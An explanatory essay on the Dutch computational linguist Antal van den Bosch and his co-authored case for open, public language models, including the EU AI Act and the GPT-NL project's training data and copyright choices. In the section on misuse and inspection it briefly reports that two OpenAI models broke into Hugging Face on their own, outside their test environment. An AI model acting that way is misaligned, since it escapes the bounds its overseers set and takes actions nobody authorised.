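# Antal van den Bosch's case for open European and Dutch language models

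## Antal van den Bosch and the texts in which he makes the case

Antal van den Bosch is a Dutch computational linguist and professor of Language, Communication and Computation at Utrecht University. He works on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word-piece and can therefore generate text. Since 2023 he has argued, mostly with the media scholars Fabian Ferrari and José van Dijck, that people outside the AI companies should be able to inspect such models, and that Europe should fund public alternatives to closed commercial systems. The Dutch government has paid for one such alternative, GPT-NL, which the research organisation TNO built with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes. It was ready for use in February 2026, according to CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready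 for use* (2026).

Van den Bosch came to the question as a builder of language software. Ferrari is first author of the texts on how governments should treat AI, so readers looking for van den Bosch's own views need to check who signed each text.

### Career and posts

Van den Bosch was born in 1969 in Made, in the south of the Netherlands. He studied computational linguistics at Tilburg and received his doctorate in computer science from Maastricht in 1997. For his doctoral research, he trained computers to pronounce unfamiliar words using several linguistic theories, and had to conclude that they did better with less theory. In his inaugural lecture at Nijmegen on 9 November 2012, *Taal in Uitvoering* (roughly, "Language at Work"), he recalled this as an example of an approach he had taken throughout his research, which was to remove the grammar and see whether the machine performed worse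 without it.

In Tilburg he worked with Walter Daelemans on memory-based language processing. Van den Bosch and Daelemans (2013), in *Implicit Schemata and Categories in Memory-based Language Processing*, define this method as storing examples during learning and reasoning by analogy during processing. For a new case, the program finds the most similar stored examples and bases its answer on theirs. The two wrote a book on the method, and between 2006 and 2011 van den Bosch's word predictor, *WOPR*, used it to predict the next word in a text.

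Radboud University in Nijmegen made him professor of example-based language modelling in 2011. His inaugural lecture the following year is mostly about translation, spelling and what linguists might learn from machines, but a section headed "open onderzoek" (open research) anticipates his later case. He argued that researchers should release good software as open source because other scientists can then replicate the results and the idea behind the software spreads further. His group's papers on its most used program had drawn perhaps a few hundred citations at best, while users had downloaded the program thousands of times. He also criticised scientists who keep their data or software to themselves after publishing.

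He was more careful about text. The field had learned from large publicly funded collections of Dutch that it must respect the rights in the texts, and he did not want to encroach on those rights. He hoped that more people and institutions would choose to share under licences such as Creative Commons. So in 2012 he already wanted software to be open without qualification, but thought text should be open only where the owners agreed.

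Van den Bosch also told his audience that no single system would solve everything. As long as nobody could fit knowledge of the world into one big model, he said, researchers should build a small, single-purpose model for each of their questions. He had built one himself to find old newspaper reports of threatened strikes. Ten years later, a few companies were selling general models that could attempt nearly all such tasks, and his arguments about sharing software applied to products whose owners did not intend to share them.

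Van den Bosch became director of the Meertens Institute, the Royal Academy's research institute for Dutch language and culture, in 2017. The University of Amsterdam gave him a special chair with two lines of research, "AI for language, and language for AI" (UvA, 2020). His Utrecht chair dates from 1 September 2022, according to the Centre for Digital Humanities' *Antal van den Bosch appointed Professor of Language, Communication and Computation*. Utrecht University's list of his media appearances includes an expert comment he gave the press a week later, before ChatGPT existed, on why AI did not yet have a sufficient command of Dutch.

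Three other posts bear on how one reads his case, and their dates are not equally firm.

The first is at NWO, the Dutch Research Council, which distributes public research money. The education minister appointed him to its executive board, as NWO-I, the council's institutes organisation, told its staff, and he started on 1 July 2023 as chair of the domain for social sciences and humanities. "The combination of science and governance attracts me," he said in Utrecht University's *Antal van den Bosch to be new chair Domain SSH*. An undated biography by the Brussels think tank FEPS, *Antal van den Bosch*, says he has held the post since that day; the university's current staff page, *Prof. dr. Antal van den Bosch*, lists him as vice dean on his faculty's board. His interview about GPT-NL, the chapter on conditional computing and the 2025 paper all came out after he joined NWO's board, so in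 them he asks for public investment in AI as someone who has helped distribute public research money. GPT-NL's money, however, came from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, as TNO announced in *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023), so his NWO role is only loosely connected to that project.

The other two posts appear in an undated profile by the Centre for Digital Humanities: member of the board of directors of CLARIN, a European infrastructure that gives researchers access to language data and tools, and Amazon Scholar, a title Amazon gives to academics who work for it part-time. The profile carries his Utrecht title, which places it around September 2022 or later, but it gives no start or end date for either post. (CLARIN is easily confused with CLARIAH, a Dutch infrastructure for the humanities; he led the CLARIAH+ project from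 2019 to 2023, according to the KNAW, the Royal Academy.)

CLARIN's purpose, sharing language data, fits van den Bosch's case. His post at Amazon gives him no obvious motive for making that case, since Amazon is one of the companies whose hold on computing power Ferrari aims to loosen. If anything, he was arguing against the interests of a company that had engaged him. Readers of a case against dependence on large technology companies would still want to know about the tie.

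### How a language model is made

Van den Bosch opened the 2012 lecture with a sentence he spoke one word at a time: *U weet wat ik ga zeggen*, "You know what I am going to say". He then showed how a simple computer model would have guessed the sentence word by word. The model had counted which words followed which in four billion words of Dutch text. At each step it ranked the possible next words by how often they had followed the previous one, two or three words.

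| Words so far | Word that came next | Its rank among the guesses |
|---|---|---|
| U | weet | 6th of several thousand |
| U weet | wat | 8th of 110 |
| U weet wat | ik | 6th of 12 |
| U weet wat ik | ga | 9th of a few dozen |
| U weet wat ik ga | zeggen | 2nd, after *doen* ("do") |

The model never ranked the right word first, but its list of suggestions always included it, which was already useful. In Van den Bosch's experiments, people who accepted the model's good suggestions while typing could skip 40 percent or more of their keystrokes. The drawback was the program's size, since it had to store an enormous amount of data. He called it a very large table of contents of the Dutch language.

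Today's models do the same job by other means. The mathematics is short, and *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) states it in the usual form:

$$\Pr(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here the *x*'s are tokens, the words or word-pieces into which a program cuts the text. The probability of a whole text equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. A program that can estimate the next token well can therefore, in principle, estimate the probability of any text. It can also write new text by choosing one likely token after another.

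Making such a model starts with collecting text, nowadays far more than four billion words. The developers split it into tokens and feed it to a neural network, which is a very long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers. For each position in the text, the network produces a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this many times across the whole collection. The final numbers are called the weights, and they are the product of this expensive process.

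The network also uses more of the preceding text than the 2012 model did. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) describes prediction as a function that takes the entire preceding sequence of tokens and returns the single next token. Usually only a few of the earlier tokens matter for the prediction, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones. A modern network can pick up a name from the previous paragraph, which a program that uses only the last three words would miss.

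Much of the argument about openness depends on the difference between a model's training text and its weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and adapt it. Van den Bosch has done this himself. His publication record, *Antal van den Bosch*, includes a February 2025 paper on retraining Whisper, a speech recogniser whose weights OpenAI has released, to make it more inclusive for Dutch speakers. But the weights are numbers, and nobody can tell from them which books or newspapers were used in training. A company can therefore publish an "open-weight" model without disclosing where the text came from and on what terms. A memory-based model differs because it consists of its stored examples.

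### Application, foundation model, infrastructure

Someone who types a question into ChatGPT is using a stack of three things, each of which may have a different owner. Ferrari distinguishes them in *The age of digital democracy*, a chapter in the 2024 Progressive Yearbook.

The top layer is the application, the website or app that the user sees, such as ChatGPT. The middle layer is the foundation model, a large trained model on which developers can build many different applications. When Ferrari wrote, ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The bottom layer is the computing infrastructure, which consists of data centres, specialised chips and processing power. A company has to pay for it to train the model and then to answer every question. Microsoft owned this layer for ChatGPT. Ferrari cites a 2023 estimate that a conversation of 20 to 50 questions and answers used about half a litre of fresh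 water for cooling, a figure that applies to that year's models and data centres.

Ferrari examines which AI companies depend on which others. OpenAI owned both its application and its model, while many smaller companies owned only an application and paid OpenAI a fee to use its model, which made OpenAI a gatekeeper for their products. He therefore objected when French and German representatives suggested, late in 2023, that the EU's AI Act should exempt the providers of foundation models, since the smaller companies would have borne the burden of compliance for a model they could not control. (The Act as adopted in 2024 does put duties on the providers.) The model companies in turn depended on the owners of the data centres, OpenAI on Microsoft and Anthropic on Amazon. Ferrari saw no prospect of fair competition in data centres, because a worldwide network costs so much to build and the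 early builders had such a head start. He concluded that Europe should treat this infrastructure as a public utility, like water or electricity.

One can accept the three layers without accepting that conclusion, and use them to see what a given proposal would change. A government that pays for a foundation model, as the Dutch government did with GPT-NL, has acted on the middle layer but may still have to rent the bottom one. Releasing a model's weights also does not determine who owns the chips it runs on.

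### The texts and their authors

The case is spread over six texts, in this order:

- "Foundation models and the privatization of public knowledge", a three-page commentary by Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2023), which calls for models that are open and public.
- A briefing to the Ministry of Economic Affairs, the ministry that pays for GPT-NL, in which Ferrari and his co-authors address the government directly.
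- "Observe, inspect, modify: Three conditions for generative AI governance", a full-length article by the same three authors in *New Media & Society* (online 2023, in print May 2025), on what outsiders must be able to do with an AI system before anyone can govern it.
- An interview with van den Bosch by SURF, "AI lets scientists work magic with language" (2024), in which he talks about his career, the future of AI and GPT-NL.
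- A chapter on conditional computing (December 2024), with Ferrari again as first author, on the strings that governments should attach to public money for AI.
- *Memory-based Language Models* (2025), by van den Bosch, Risco Patón and colleagues, a technical paper of October 2025 on a model that runs entirely on ordinary processors.

The three-conditions article appeared online in 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release, but Utrecht's publication list gives its print date, May 2025. A reader who goes by that date might mistake the article for a comment on the AI Act as adopted, or on the models of 2025.

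The Centre for Digital Humanities announced the interview on 19 June 2024 as a conversation in which Van den Bosch shares his ideas on the country's "own open AI-language model", GPT-NL (*SURF interview*, 2024). SURF is one of the model's three builders, so he was speaking to an interested party, and before the model was finished. The interview can therefore show what he hoped for from GPT-NL, but it is not an independent assessment of the model.

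Ferrari is first author of all the governance texts: the commentary, the briefing, the three-conditions article and the chapter on conditional computing. The first author has usually done most of the writing, but the order of names does not show who had which idea. Van den Bosch put his name to all four texts, so it is fair to hold him to their claims, but less fair to quote their sentences as his. Ferrari alone wrote the yearbook chapter with the three layers. It cites the 2023 commentary in a footnote, but neither van den Bosch nor van Dijck is committed to what it says about "democratising the means of AI production".

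Van den Bosch has said much less about openness in his own name. Besides the interview and the passage in the 2012 lecture, he made a remark in 2023, when the Royal Holland Society of Sciences and Humanities, the country's oldest learned society, admitted him as a member. "Unlike 'big tech' solutions, academic research offers openness and responsible development of AI," he said in a university release that India Education Diary reprinted as *Expert Professors from Utrecht University join the RHSSH*. This claim is about universities and flatters his own profession. It does not mention public utilities or conditions on computing funding, which he has argued for only together with Ferrari.

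The October 2025 paper, written with four colleagues, is the only text on the list with Van den Bosch as first author. It describes a working model, Olifant, and contains no policy programme. He and his colleagues call the model's internal workings "simple and fully transparent", and they compare it with two older neural models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, on accuracy, speed and estimated emissions. In the governance texts, he and his co-authors ask the owners of large models to let others look inside. Here he returns to the method he and Daelemans developed in Tilburg, in which anyone with a copy can look up the examples.

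## What he means by open and by public models

In their 2023 commentary, van den Bosch, Ferrari and van Dijck distinguish open foundation models from public ones. A model is open if outsiders can inspect it in detail and replicate it, and public if society treats it as a utility that everyone can use. AlgoSoc's *Foundation models and the privatization of public knowledge* (2023), a summary from van Dijck's research programme, gives both definitions and the argument behind them. A model can have one property without the other, so each needs its own argument.

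### Why outsiders need access

The authors begin by noting that people increasingly use language models to produce knowledge, and that the leading models belong to private companies. OpenAI started as a nonprofit but had partly become a capped-profit company, with Microsoft as a major investor. These companies also do not disclose how they made their models. In 2023 some information was available about the data behind OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM, but not about its exact composition and sources. The authors argue that without the training data and procedures, outsiders cannot thoroughly inspect, replicate or test a model, and that this puts the integrity of public knowledge at risk. They conclude that regulators and researchers must have access.

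The claim about testing needs a qualification, because anyone with an account can test what a closed model does by asking it questions. However, they cannot establish why it does well or badly. If a chatbot passes a medical exam, a researcher who cannot search the training text cannot be sure whether it included the exam.

The conclusion is also narrower than the word "open" suggests. The definition does not specify who may inspect a model, so a company could meet it by giving access only to regulators and researchers. Besides access, the authors want technical safeguards, legal measures and better AI literacy among citizens.

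### Why openness is not enough

A published model is of little use to people who cannot afford to run it. Utrecht University's *UU researchers advise government on regulation of ChatGPT and other generative AI* describes the briefing in which the three researchers told the Ministry of Economic Affairs what follows from this. The government counted more than 1.5 million Dutch users of generative AI, and several ministries were writing a joint "vision" on it.

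Much of the briefing is about precision. The authors told the ministry that good governance depends on exact definitions and clearly specified transparency duties. The EU was then drafting its AI Act and had not specified which technical details companies must make accessible, or to whom. The authors wanted independent researchers to have access to "clearly defined layers of information" so they could inspect and test the models in depth.

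They added that regulation would not be enough, because a handful of American and Chinese companies dominate the field. The government, they said, should also invest in "open and public alternatives". They gave the open-source language model BLOOM as an example and called it promising, but they expected such models to keep needing state support, especially to compete with the computing infrastructure of the large technology companies.

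Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) came to much the same view in *If open source is to win, it must go public*. They point out that a model, unlike ordinary software, takes substantial resources to use, which only a few organisations can currently provide: computing power, further training, deployment and oversight. They want "public AI" to fill this gap, by which they mean infrastructure and institutions that keep models accessible, sustainable and governed in the public interest.

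Their definition covers who governs a model, while "a utility accessible to all" is vague about this. A private water company can be a utility as long as it has to supply everyone on regulated terms. By that standard, a public model might belong to the state, depend on state subsidy, or belong to a company required to serve everyone, though the briefing leans towards subsidy.

### Observe, inspect, modify

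*Observe, inspect, modify* (2023) turns the demand for openness into three conditions for governing generative AI: industrial observability, public inspectability and technical modifiability. Its three authors want people to see AI systems as "negotiable objects" made of parts that a government can regulate, rather than as mysterious forces. Ferrari explains the conditions at length in his own chapter, "The Governance of Generative AI", in *Governing the Digital Society* (2025), edited by van Dijck, van Es and colleagues. He wrote it before the EU adopted the AI Act and tests each condition against drafts of the Act.

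**Industrial observability** means that regulators and researchers can identify what they are supposed to govern and follow it as it changes. (Ferrari's chapter calls this "analytical observability".) They need to see how the application, the model and the computing infrastructure depend on one another, and to distinguish the model's network design, training data and training procedure. Ferrari compares this with a German law on high-speed share trading, under which regulators had to separate the trading algorithm from the platform and the firm before they could identify manipulative algorithms. The drafts of the AI Act improved in this respect. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no explicit provisions on generative AI, while the text that circulated in January 2024 had rules for "general-purpose AI models", which the authors call foundation models.

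**Public inspectability** means that external inspectors, or the general public, can examine a model in detail. Following the AI researcher Irene Solaiman, Ferrari places several levels of access between secrecy and publication, such as staged release, use through a company's servers, and downloading. He objected that the draft Act did not specify which components a regulator could open.

**Technical modifiability** means being able to change the model when an inspection shows that it harms public values such as privacy. The draft required developers to build in "adequate safeguards" against unlawful output, but Ferrari found no technical detail on how anyone would enforce a change.

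For the second and third conditions, Ferrari uses a list of five layers that he credits to joint work with van den Bosch and van Dijck.

| Layer | What an inspector would examine | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text, images or video | The developer, before training |
| Fine-tuning data, for later training on a particular task | Dialogues, labelled text | Whoever adapts the model |
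| Network architecture | A configuration file | The developer, before training; users, if they can retrain the model |
| Weights | A weights file | Developers and users, by training; editing them by hand makes no sense |
| Scripts for training and for producing output | Computer code | The developer, or users who train from scratch |

The last column shows that the timing of access matters. An inspector who finds private medical records in the training data of a finished model cannot simply have them deleted from the weights. The developer would have to retrain the model on corrected data, which Ferrari calls challenging. Access that comes only after release can therefore reveal a fault too late to fix it easily. Ferrari also treats the three conditions as dependent on one another, since observing a system achieves nothing if regulators cannot access its parts.

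### What the AI Act requires in December 2026

The Act is now in force and gives regulators much of what the authors asked for. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as loss of human control.

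The AI Office can demand technical documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it where necessary, order a company to take corrective measures, and impose fines, according to Gao Ya (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI oversight enters the 'substantive enforcement' stage"). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

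Measured against the three conditions, the Act does well on observability, because it defines what is to be regulated and puts one office in charge of it. The power to order corrective measures partly meets the modifiability condition. Inspectability is greater for the AI Office, which can access the model itself, than for the public, which gets a summary of the training content. A summary can show what kinds of sources a company used, but nobody can search it for a particular book or rebuild the model from it.

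Independent researchers, for whom the briefing proposed defined layers of access, fare worst. None of the duties that the Commission listed in July entitles them to more than the public gets. The Act also requires labels on chatbots and AI-generated images, but users learn from these only that they are dealing with AI, not how a company made the model.

### Three hard cases

TNO's *Open and European language models* (2026) points out that the Act grants certain exemptions to free and open-source models. A company may therefore gain legally from calling its model open. The Interior Ministry commissioned TNO's full report, which is meant to make such labels harder to misuse. Van der Weide, van Baalen and colleagues (2026), in *Open en Europese taalmodellen bij de overheid* ("Open and European language models in government"), distinguish five grades of openness, from closed models to "fully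 open source" ones, whose makers publish everything, including all the training data. In practice most models are either closed or open-weight.

A closed commercial model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, fails the test of openness at every layer. Users reach it only through the company's service, and the company keeps the weights, training data, code and architecture secret. Yet someone without technical skills will find it far more accessible than a model they have to install. If "accessible to all" meant only that anyone can sign up, the closed model would come close to being public. The authors' word "utility" has to exclude it, and does so only if the word implies a supply that the owner cannot reprice or withdraw at will.

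BLOOM, by contrast, is open but not yet public. Van der Weide and colleagues put BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions, in their most open grade. Researchers can inspect its data as well as its weights, which is what the commentary asks for. But people who download such a model still need the hardware and expertise to run it, and civil servants in TNO's workshops named both as obstacles. Whether BLOOM becomes public depends on someone paying to run it for others, as the authors told the ministry.

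The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, the model has a trillion parameters, or weights, and uses 52 billion of them for any one task, and a compressed version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. A ministry or a university could buy that hardware, but few households could. Van der Weide and colleagues say that models above 70 billion parameters often need a data centre.

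The weights of Large 4 are available, so its openness depends on whether Mistral discloses the training data and procedures. Mistral advertises a "clear lineage from inception to release", but this assurance concerns the company's own records and does not let outsiders check the training text. For Mistral Large 3, the company's previous large model, the European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers disclose, lists downloadable weights but no information on the training data and no training code. Large 4 meets the commentary's definition only if Mistral discloses much more than it did for Large 3.

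Nor is it public in the authors' sense, because a private company decides whether to release the next version and on what terms. Mistral published Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows free use, adaptation and redistribution. Before Large 4 was released, Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company was expected to write its own licence for it. Still, anyone can download the weights. If the licence allows it, a government can run the model on its own machines and offer it to citizens as a service, which it cannot do with GPT-5. A private firm's open-weight model can thus become the basis of a public one without the state having to train anything.

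Large 4 is European by most measures. Van der Weide and colleagues ask where the developer is based and who controls it, where the data and infrastructure are, and whether the developer trained the model on European languages and values. Mistral is based in Paris, trained Large 4 in its own European data centres, and included every official EU language. But the TNO researchers warn that a customer who runs a Mistral model through Microsoft's cloud has a European model on an American platform, and that foreign investors could buy the company. They rate GPT-NL higher on control over data, although its makers do not publish the full training set. TNO is one of those makers, so it has an interest in the comparison. None of the researchers' criteria covers whether everyone can use the model, and a government that buys an open, European model is not necessarily buying a public one.

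### Misuse, and inspection without publication

Critics of open models point out that a company cannot recall weights once people have copied them, whereas it can correct a closed model overnight or cut off a user who abuses it. Van der Weide and colleagues list misuse among the drawbacks of open models, since malicious users can remove the safeguards and generate harmful content. Mistral reports that Large 4, as released, refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests in cybersecurity tests, but someone who has the weights can retrain the model to refuse less.

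Ferrari concedes part of this. He thinks an open model without adequate safety measures may be no better than a closed one with robust controls, and he cites Alpaca, a Stanford model that went offline over safety concerns. The best reply is to ask how much a release adds to what attackers already have. On a test of finding, reproducing and patching software bugs, Large 4 scored 79 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which people can also download, scored 76, so withholding Large 4 would have denied attackers little. Mistral also spent about three weeks testing the model with developers, security specialists and government authorities before releasing the weights.

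This reply works only for models roughly level with those already available, so the objection to releasing the weights still stands for a model well ahead of the others. The objection has less force against the commentary's actual demand, which companies could meet by letting researchers work on their premises or servers. Replication remains a problem, because a team with all the data and code and enough computing power can build a copy that, like released weights, nobody can recall.

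The other objection is that somebody should inspect models, but nothing needs to be published. Regulators could look at the training data in confidence, which would protect trade secrets, personal data and copyrighted books. The AI Act largely works this way, and the authors disagree with it less than their wording suggests, since they also asked for access for regulators and researchers. GPT-NL would need an arrangement of this kind because its training set contains copyrighted text.

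Confidential inspection does depend on how capable and alert the regulator is. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside the test environment. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, so the episode is weak evidence of how the office will perform once it has them, but it shows how much an authority may depend on what companies choose to report.

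Van der Weide and colleagues also note that harmful influences from training data are hard to recognise in a finished model, and that neither researchers nor regulators know exactly what to look for. Having more people examine the models with different questions would improve the chances of finding these influences. Europe could arrange this without publishing model weights, by giving accredited researchers the kind of access that the AI Office now has. Van der Weide and colleagues asked for something close to that in their briefing, and it is the part of their case for openness that neither objection defeats.

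## GPT-NL, Dutch-language data and copyright

In a 2012 lecture, van den Bosch said that software should be released freely but text shared only where its owners agree. GPT-NL's builders have largely followed this rule. In a 2023 commentary, he, Ferrari and van Dijck called for more openness, because nobody can replicate a model without the text it was trained on. GPT-NL shows how hard it is to meet both demands at once.

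GPT-NL's builders made the choices themselves. TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* ("The development of GPT-NL", 2026) lists the people who gathered the data and the outside experts who helped them, and van den Bosch is not among them.

### From announcement to pilots

TNO announced in November 2023 that the Dutch government had pledged €13.5 million for GPT-NL. The IT magazine Computable reported that the model would be open and everyone would be able to see how the software worked and how the AI reached its conclusions. That last promise was ambitious, because no developer can yet fully explain how a large neural network reaches its conclusions.

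About 25 people from several organisations worked on GPT-NL. According to the team's slides (GPT-NL, 2026), training ran from 16 June to 15 December on 88 Nvidia H100 chips in the supercomputer Snellius. The model has 26 billion parameters and follows the design of Meta's Llama 3, but the team trained the weights from scratch. It can handle 4,096 tokens at once, about 3,000 words, which is enough for a letter from the tax office but not for a long policy report.

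GPT-NL's makers want it to summarise and simplify text, and to answer questions from documents that the user supplies. They did not set out to match the best commercial models. TNO's *Time setter story* (2026) includes the quotation "We are not building a Ferrari" and compares the model to a Fiat for some applications and perhaps a bicycle for others.

Five pilots of GPT-NL began in February 2026. One tests it in Gem, a chatbot that nearly thirty municipalities use. Another tests it in HIP, an assistant that helps civil servants write letters people can understand, and a third in the Interior Ministry's assistant for questions about government services. GPT-NL's makers are running the other two. The Netherlands Forensic Institute is fine-tuning the model to classify evidence, and TNO is trying it on its own servers for confidential work. TNO's rule for its staff is "Copilot, tenzij" ("Copilot,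 unless"), which makes Microsoft's assistant the default and GPT-NL the exception.

CIO Platform described the model as ready for use in February, but only a handful of chosen organisations could use it then. TNO planned a wider release, for researchers as well as paying customers, in the second half of 2026. In November, TNO's project page, *GPT-NL*, announced no general release and still referred readers to the February progress report. It mentioned a new trial in the newsrooms of the publisher DPG Media.

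### The training text

van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, list the sources of the text that the project can publish. It includes 36 billion tokens of Dutch that, they say, no other training collection contains. The project obtained about 25 billion more Dutch tokens under agreements with news publishers and other partners.

| Dutch text | Billions of tokens | Published |
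|---|---|---|
| Municipal council documents | 14.1 | yes |
| Other Dutch government, parliamentary and court documents | 9.1 | yes |
| YouTube transcripts, machine-translated into Dutch | 6.2 | yes |
| Old books, newspapers and letters from the national library and archives | 4.1 | yes |
| EU documents and Belgian company bylaws | 1.4 | yes |
| Sentences generated from Wikidata, a database of facts | 1.3 | yes |
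| School materials, science and web pages | 0.2 | yes |
| News and other licensed text | about 25 | only a description |

Dutch makes up only about a ninth of the training data. The rest is 207 billion tokens of English, 232 billion of computer code, and 48 billion of German and Danish. The team added German and Danish because related languages can help a model learn Dutch from less text.

Nearly two thirds of the published Dutch comes from Dutch public bodies. That suits a model for civil servants, but council minutes are a narrow sample of how people write. The KB, the national library, contributed all its royalty-free digital texts, and the archive material is at least a hundred years old. Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that the public collection has little recent information about the world, a gap the news archives were meant to fill.

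Other organisations' models wrote or translated about a fifth of the published Dutch text, which complicates TNO's claim that training from scratch keeps the model from inheriting the unclear data provenance of existing models. For the Wikidata text, a script turned each fact into a Dutch sentence, and Microsoft's model Phi-4 then rephrased it. Van Oort and colleagues accept this method only where the facts come from a lawful, traceable source, but the wording still comes from a model trained on someone else's text. One of their examples, "Willem-Alexander heeft de titel Prins van Oranje" ("Willem-Alexander has the title Prince of Orange"), has been out of date since 2013, when he became king and the title passed to his daughter.

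### The exception for text and data mining

EU copyright law would have let the team use much more text. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone with lawful access to a text copy it for text and data mining (analysis by computer), even to train a commercial model, unless the owner has opted out. On the web, the opt-out must be machine-readable, such as a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. Owners who do not opt out have no right to payment under this exception.

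The GPT-NL team used copyrighted text only if the owner had agreed or had published it under a sufficiently permissive licence. Van Oort and colleagues write that the team avoided most of the web partly because owners may opt out in any machine-readable form, and no available crawler reliably recognises all of these forms. Common Crawl, the large public archive of web pages, checks robots.txt, so it can miss opt-outs made in other ways.

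The team worked with the Dutch Language Institute and KU Leuven to build a tool that finds Creative Commons licences in Common Crawl pages. The resulting collection held 2.8 billion Dutch tokens. GPT-NL's builders then dropped every site whose licence was too restrictive or that they had not checked by hand, and kept 37 million words. By comparison, HPLT, a web collection they chose not to use, has more than 150 billion Dutch tokens.

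The team also left out Wikipedia, the best free collection of Dutch text, because of its "share-alike" licence, which requires anyone who adapts the text to publish the result under the same licence. The courts have not settled whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training text, but the team assumed that it might, because models can memorise passages. In that case, using Wikipedia could have obliged TNO to release GPT-NL under the share-alike licence, which did not fit its plan to sell licences. In Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), the copyright specialist Paul Keller argues that the team's assumption is almost certainly wrong, because the share-alike condition does not apply to a model's weights.

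### How the data owners are to be paid

The largest agreement is with members of NDP Nieuwsmedia, the association of private news publishers. According to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), it covers the archives of more than 30 national and regional titles, and the publishers and the news agency ANP together contributed over 20 billion tokens. The publishers feared that users might extract their articles from the model, so the builders agreed to technical measures against that. Contributors can join a Content Board, which gives them a say in the model's future.

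Contributors receive nothing in advance. Once GPT-NL earns money from licences, they together get half of the net revenue. If the net revenue were €1 million in a year, more than thirty news titles and all the other contributors would share €500,000. Keller expects much less, because he doubts that the model can compete. The Auteursbond, the Dutch authors' union, has pointed out that it is unclear whether the publishers will pass anything on to the journalists who wrote the articles.

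Keller would replace the opt-out with a levy. Developers could train on any publicly available text, and every company that earned money from such a model would pay into a fund for publishers, archives, open platforms such as Wikipedia, and public AI. He notes that GPT-NL's scheme already resembles a levy, with a shared pot and a formula for dividing it, but the money comes from only one model. A levy would also apply to the companies that earn the most, which would never sign such an agreement voluntarily. But owners would lose the right to refuse, which goes against the principle of van den Bosch's 2012 lecture that the owner decides whether to share. Rightholders have so far opposed the idea.

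Other owners have been more hesitant than the newspapers. The copyright working group of UKB, the consortium of Dutch university libraries, drafted conditions for training models on student theses, dissertations and articles that are not open access (UKB, 2025). The document is dated 16 December 2025, one day after GPT-NL's training ended.

### Why licensed text makes a model harder to replicate

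The publishers licensed their archives to GPT-NL, not to the public, so the team can release only metadata describing their contents. The withheld text makes up about 5 percent of the training set but about 40 percent of its Dutch text. Another team could download nearly all the English text and code but could not recreate the Dutch part of the training set.

Developers who scrape the web cannot republish the text they collect either, since the copyright exception allows copying for analysis but not redistribution. However, someone else can often get the same pages from Common Crawl. To obtain the Dutch news archives, a second team would have to negotiate its own contract with the publishers. Respecting owners' wishes can therefore make a model harder to replicate.

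The agreements are also why TNO releases the weights only under a controlled licence, so that it knows who uses the model and can tell them about changes, for example after an owner has withdrawn text. The builders first planned to let owners leave whenever they liked, but then realised that they could not keep retraining the model. An owner who leaves can now either have the team try to block their text from appearing in the output or keep receiving payment until a new version replaces the old one. Both options work only if customers install the update, and TNO could not trace those customers if anyone could download and share the weights.

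GPT-NL does publish a good deal:

- the source code, including the programs that clean the text;
- the public collection, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, if they credit the source;
- notes on the risks of each dataset in that collection;
- metadata on the licensed text, and the rules for dividing the revenue.

Outsiders can learn much more about GPT-NL's training text than about that of Mistral Large 3, which remains undisclosed. But they need TNO's permission to test GPT-NL, while anyone can download Mistral Large 3's weights. WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenEuroLLM, a European research consortium, had released the weights, training code, logs and a large part of the training data for its model Prelude 9B. By the standard of the 2023 commentary, Prelude is the more open of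 the two public projects, though GPT-NL is more careful about owners' consent.

### What is known about its performance

Few people outside the project have been able to use GPT-NL, so the evidence on its quality is limited and contradictory. The team reports that it summarises better than older models, such as "ChatGPT-3" and the American open model OLMo 2. Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the Forensic Institute's part of the project until September 2025, drew a much less favourable conclusion from scores TNO published in a technical document. According to Open Future's account of his analysis, at least two of three other models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2) beat GPT-NL on each of four Dutch tests, and GPT-NL scored barely better than random guessing on factual knowledge.

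Keller also compared GPT-NL with Apertus, a Swiss public model whose makers used the open web but removed the pages of owners who had opted out. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, less than a third of GPT-NL's size, did better on all four tests. He concludes that the decision not to use lawful web text is limiting GPT-NL's performance.

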